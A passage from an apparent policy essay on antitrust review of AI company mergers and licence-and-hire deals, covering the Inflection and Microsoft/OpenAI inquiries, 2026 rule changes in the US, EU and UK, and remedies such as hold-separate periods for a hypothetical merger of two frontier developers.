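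A review of Google's acquisition of DeepMind in 2014 might have changed nothing. DeepMind had almost no revenue and no product competing with Google's, so the Commission would have had to foresee, nine years ahead, that general-purpose AI models would become a major market and that DeepMind would be good at making them. Blankertz and colleagues accept that lower thresholds would achieve little if officials kept judging deals the same way.

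Britain's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows a further difficulty, that control can change gradually. The CMA asked for comments on the partnership in December 2023, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. It opened a formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that the partnership did not qualify for review because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not turned into actual control. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Open and shut* that it took 15 months to settle what was mainly a question of jurisdiction, and that important parts of the partnership changed in the meantime. The CMA judged that Microsoft had gained its influence in 2019, so the four-month deadline for examining that step had long passed.

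The Inflection case went faster. Microsoft announced the hiring of Inflection staff on 19 March 2024, and the CMA opened its inquiry in July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*. The CMA had jurisdiction this time but expected no substantial loss of competition. A start-up with an excellent team but few users will usually look unimportant on that test. Microsoft had also hired the staff before the inquiry began, so the review came too late to prevent the move.

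A merger between Alder and Wren would be much easier to judge. The price would be far above any reporting threshold based on a deal's value, and both companies would already sell competing models. If five developers had equal shares of the market, any two would together hold 40 per cent, well above the US Supreme Court's 30 per cent presumption. The missed deals suggest that early review could miss the next DeepMind, but they are weak evidence against using it for today's leading developers.

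### How AI deals avoid review

American companies must report purchases of shares or assets above certain values, which the FTC last updated in February 2026 (Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues, *HSR Update*, 2026). Hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, which the conservative think tank American Action Forum considers one of the main attractions of licence-and-hire deals (*FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*). An exclusive patent licence can count as an asset under the reporting rules, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, which may be why Microsoft and Nvidia took non-exclusive licences from Inflection and Groq.

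In March 2026 the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued jointly with the Justice Department, described an increase in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor. Some leave the start-up "intact but not competitively viable". In others, the buyer acquires convertible securities, which it can later exchange for voting shares. The buyer may not have to report anything until the exchange, and the agencies say the competitor is already gone by then.

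The FTC's top antitrust official said that month that some of these hiring deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). If so, some may already be illegal, because American rules forbid companies to structure a deal to escape notification. *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has begun to examine this, and the Justice Department's inquiry into Groq concerns the same issue. But a buyer may have chosen a licence-and-hire deal because it closes quickly and leaves the start-up's debts and lawsuits behind, so an agency would have trouble proving that the purpose was to avoid notification.

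Research on other industries suggests that companies respond to reporting rules. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) studied purchases of experimental drugs and estimated that between 5 and 7 per cent were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer shuts down a product that might have competed with its own. These purchases were unusually common just below the American reporting threshold. Thomas Wollmann (2019) found that after Congress raised that threshold in 2001, mergers between competitors increased among the newly exempt deals, while other mergers did not. The duty to report had apparently deterred some harmful deals without the agencies having to block them.

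### The rules at the end of 2026

Companies in the United States can again report mergers on a form that dates back nearly 50 years and that the FTC considers inadequate for modern deals. The FTC introduced a longer form in February 2025, and companies made more than 3,000 filings with it over the following year. A federal court in Texas struck down the longer form in February 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the FTC appealed.

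The two agencies are considering a new rule that might cover licence-and-hire deals and convertible securities, and might require a fresh filing when companies propose a remedy late. At present, companies can offer to sell part of the business near the end of a review, or even after the agency has sued, and the agency cannot extend the waiting period while it studies the offer. The agency would need to study carefully any offer to sell part of an AI developer, mainly to judge whether the buyer could train the next model.

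The Justice Department has introduced a faster merger review with a narrower request for documents. Lawyers at Paul Weiss, in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, see this as a sign of a friendlier attitude to business. A narrower request saves companies a lot of time and money when their merger is harmless, but it would be a poor way to find out how two AI developers compete on safety.

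The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December that will apply to deals notified from January 2027. They include its first guidance on killer acquisitions and more detail on how a merger may affect innovation (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). But they also explain when growing larger can help competition, and they create an "Innovation Shield" for research deals and start-up purchases that the Commission considers harmless. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wants European companies to be able to become "global champions". The Commission might therefore be more willing than before to approve a merger of two European AI developers.

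The Commission rarely blocked mergers under the old guidelines. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that over the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99 per cent of the cases it reviewed, 95 per cent of them without conditions. Those figures do not prove that it was too lenient, because companies tend not to propose deals their lawyers expect to fail.

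Guidelines explain how the Commission judges a deal, but they cannot change the turnover thresholds that determine which deals it reviews. Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, according to Bologa, so its sale to Nvidia would normally fall outside the Commission's powers, even though Nvidia is paying about 86 times that amount. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai to the Commission, and an EU court was due to rule in mid-December on Nvidia's objection to that review. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will have less scope to use such referrals to examine small but important deals.

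The British government wants the CMA to do more for economic growth. It replaced the authority's chair in January 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a Competition Reform Bill. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, the bill would give companies more time to agree remedies early in a review and move final merger decisions from independent panels to committees that include CMA board members. Critics worry that the committees would be more open to political influence.

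The bill would also limit which factors the CMA can consider when it decides whether it has power over a deal. The law firm Linklaters, in *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, notes that these limits are much more modest than the fixed thresholds other countries use. Macfarlanes, in an analysis Mondaq republished as *Refining the UK competition regime*, concludes that the CMA could still have opened its inquiries into AI partnerships under these limits. Britain would keep a flexible system, but whether the CMA used it against an important AI deal would depend considerably on who made the decisions.

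### What it costs to block a harmless merger

B is not zero, and an authority that blocks too often will lose benefits. Alder and Wren might save the cost of one frontier training programme, assumed earlier to be $5 billion a year, and spend part of it on better models or more testing. But they would save it by training one model instead of two, so most of the benefit would come from removing the independent developer that the authority wants to protect.

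Evidence from other industries suggests that some mergers produce such savings but many do not. When the American brewers Miller and Coors combined their operations in 2008, they could save on shipping by brewing Coors closer to its customers. Orley Ashenfelter, Daniel Hosken and Matthew Weinberg (2015) estimated that these savings roughly offset the price rise they would otherwise have expected from the merger. Weinberg and Nathan Miller (2017) later found that Miller, Coors and their largest rival all raised prices soon after the merger, and interpreted this as a sign of weaker competition. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce (2016) found that mergers across American manufacturing raised companies' mark-ups but had little effect on the productivity of their plants.

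Illanes, Stillerman and Vivek Bhattacharya studied completed mergers among makers of American consumer goods and asked which would have gone ahead under stricter rules. Prices rose by about 1.5 per cent on average, but the effects varied widely. The researchers estimated that antitrust agencies challenged only mergers they expected to raise prices by roughly 8 or 9 per cent or more. The agencies could probably have been much stricter in that industry without blocking many useful mergers. But groceries have measurable prices and stable products, and officials would find it much harder to tell good mergers from bad in AI.

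Stricter review may also discourage people from founding and funding start-ups. Most successful start-ups are sold rather than listed on a stock exchange, so investors who expect authorities to block sales may invest less. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found that venture capital investment tends to rise after takeovers become more common in a country. But Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2020) found that after Google or Facebook made a large software acquisition, investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 per cent over three years. They studied only a handful of acquisitions, and investors may have left some of those fields for other reasons. The two findings are compatible if investors like having many possible buyers but avoid funding start-ups that would compete with a very large company.

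Blocking one buyer also leaves other possible buyers. An authority could stop Alder from buying Wren but allow a sale to Heron, the software company, so Wren's investors would lose only the extra money that Alder would pay. Alder might be paying part of that extra to remove a competitor, and competition law has no reason to protect that part.

Two technology deals that were abandoned after regulators objected ended very differently. Adobe gave up its $20 billion purchase of the design company Figma in December 2023, after objections from British and European authorities. Figma received a $1 billion break-up fee and listed its shares in July 2025 at nearly the price Adobe had offered. Amazon dropped its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot in January 2024, after the European Commission objected. iRobot immediately cut about a third of its staff and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.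 The Commission did not cause iRobot's problems, since the company had been losing customers to Chinese competitors well before the deal collapsed, but it may have removed iRobot's last chance of rescue by a rich owner.

A frontier developer in trouble could end up more like iRobot, and its staff would leave faster. In July 2025 OpenAI's planned purchase of the AI coding company Windsurf fell through for reasons unrelated to regulators. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers the same day and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, reportedly for $2.4 billion. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. If an authority blocked Alder's purchase of a failing Wren, Alder could try to hire Wren's staff the following week.

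Competition law already has an exception for failing companies. The merging companies must show that the target would soon leave the market and that no other available buyer would be less harmful. The exception assumes that the target's assets would otherwise go to waste, which is less true of researchers than of machinery. If Wren closed and its testers moved to three other developers, a public institute and METR, more people outside Alder might be able to examine Alder's models than if Alder had bought the whole team. Splitting up the team would destroy its shared experience, but the merger could do that too.

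A company can also rescue another without integrating it immediately. Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe* reports that in October 2026 the CMA stopped BT from combining operations with TalkTalk, a smaller broadband company, while it investigated BT's £400 million rescue of the firm. Alder could similarly pay Wren's bills during a review without taking over its research.

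### Ways to keep a merger reversible

An authority that is unsure about a deal could allow it but make it easier to undo. In the calculation above, this would raise q and reduce d.

Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping Wren separate for its first year raises the chance of a successful remedy from 0.3 to 0.6, reduces the harm done before the remedy from a half to a fifth, and reduces the merger's benefits by a tenth because of the delay. The threshold then rises from about 20 to about 26 per cent. The authority could approve some mergers that it would otherwise have to block, which should appeal to companies as well as regulators. However, the experience of Giphy and Grail suggests that a business kept separate does not always stay healthy.

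Call-in powers like Italy's would help with the next acquisition like Google's of DeepMind. Officials can let most small deals proceed without review, but they have to notice the important ones in time, and start-ups face some uncertainty about which deals will be called in. Germany and Austria have instead added thresholds based on the price of the deal, since a buyer who pays billions for a company with few sales presumably expects it to become important. But the German rule also requires the target to have substantial activity in Germany, which Inflection lacked. A rule for AI could drop that condition for targets that train large models, because a model can reach customers in any country within a day.

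Requiring companies to notify the authority of licence-and-hire deals would close the most obvious gap. The rule might apply when a large AI company licenses a start-up's technology and, within a year, hires more than a quarter of the start-up's technical staff. Companies could avoid the rule by hiring slightly fewer people or waiting a little longer, so the authority would also need a general power to call in similar deals for review. The rule should delay the licence and the payments but not the hiring, because making researchers wait months for permission to change jobs would weaken the freedom to leave that makes rival employers useful for safety.

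A notification rule would probably not stop most of these deals, since the CMA reviewed the Inflection deal and cleared it. But it would give officials a complete list of deals and a chance to act before the start-up paid its money out to investors, as Poolside plans to do.

An automatic hold-separate period would begin on the day a deal closed, without the authority having to go to court or persuade the buyer. It would have prevented the early coordination between Ottobock's and Freedom's sales teams. For frontier developers, the rule should cover research as well as sales. Alder's engineers should have no access to Wren's weights, training code or experiment records, and Wren should keep its own cloud contract. Six months or a year would give an authority enough time to study the deal. A longer period would start to drive Wren's staff away.

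The most ambitious idea is to approve a merger only if the businesses stay separable for several years. Banking has a version of this. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks have had to write plans for winding themselves up, known as living wills. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest. Regulators could likewise require Alder to keep a plan for separating Wren, listing the staff, data, code and computing power that Wren would need. Once a year, outside engineers could check the plan by having Wren's team do a small training run without Alder's systems.

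If the authority enforced this condition seriously, Wren would have to keep training its own models, and Alder would lose the $5 billion a year it hoped to save by merging the two programmes. Alder might then withdraw its offer. A buyer that mainly wanted Wren's customers or a long-term stake in its research would find the condition easier to accept, so the authority could learn something about the purpose of the deal from how the companies reacted.

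Keeping Wren separable also preserves only the option of selling it later. Wren's managers would answer to Alder from the first day and would have little reason to compete hard with it or criticise its models. To preserve Wren's capacity for independent safety work in the meantime, the authority would also have to require that Wren's testers keep their own budget and remain free to publish their findings and work with outside evaluators. Alder would be more willing to accept those terms before closing, while it still needed the authority's approval, than afterwards.
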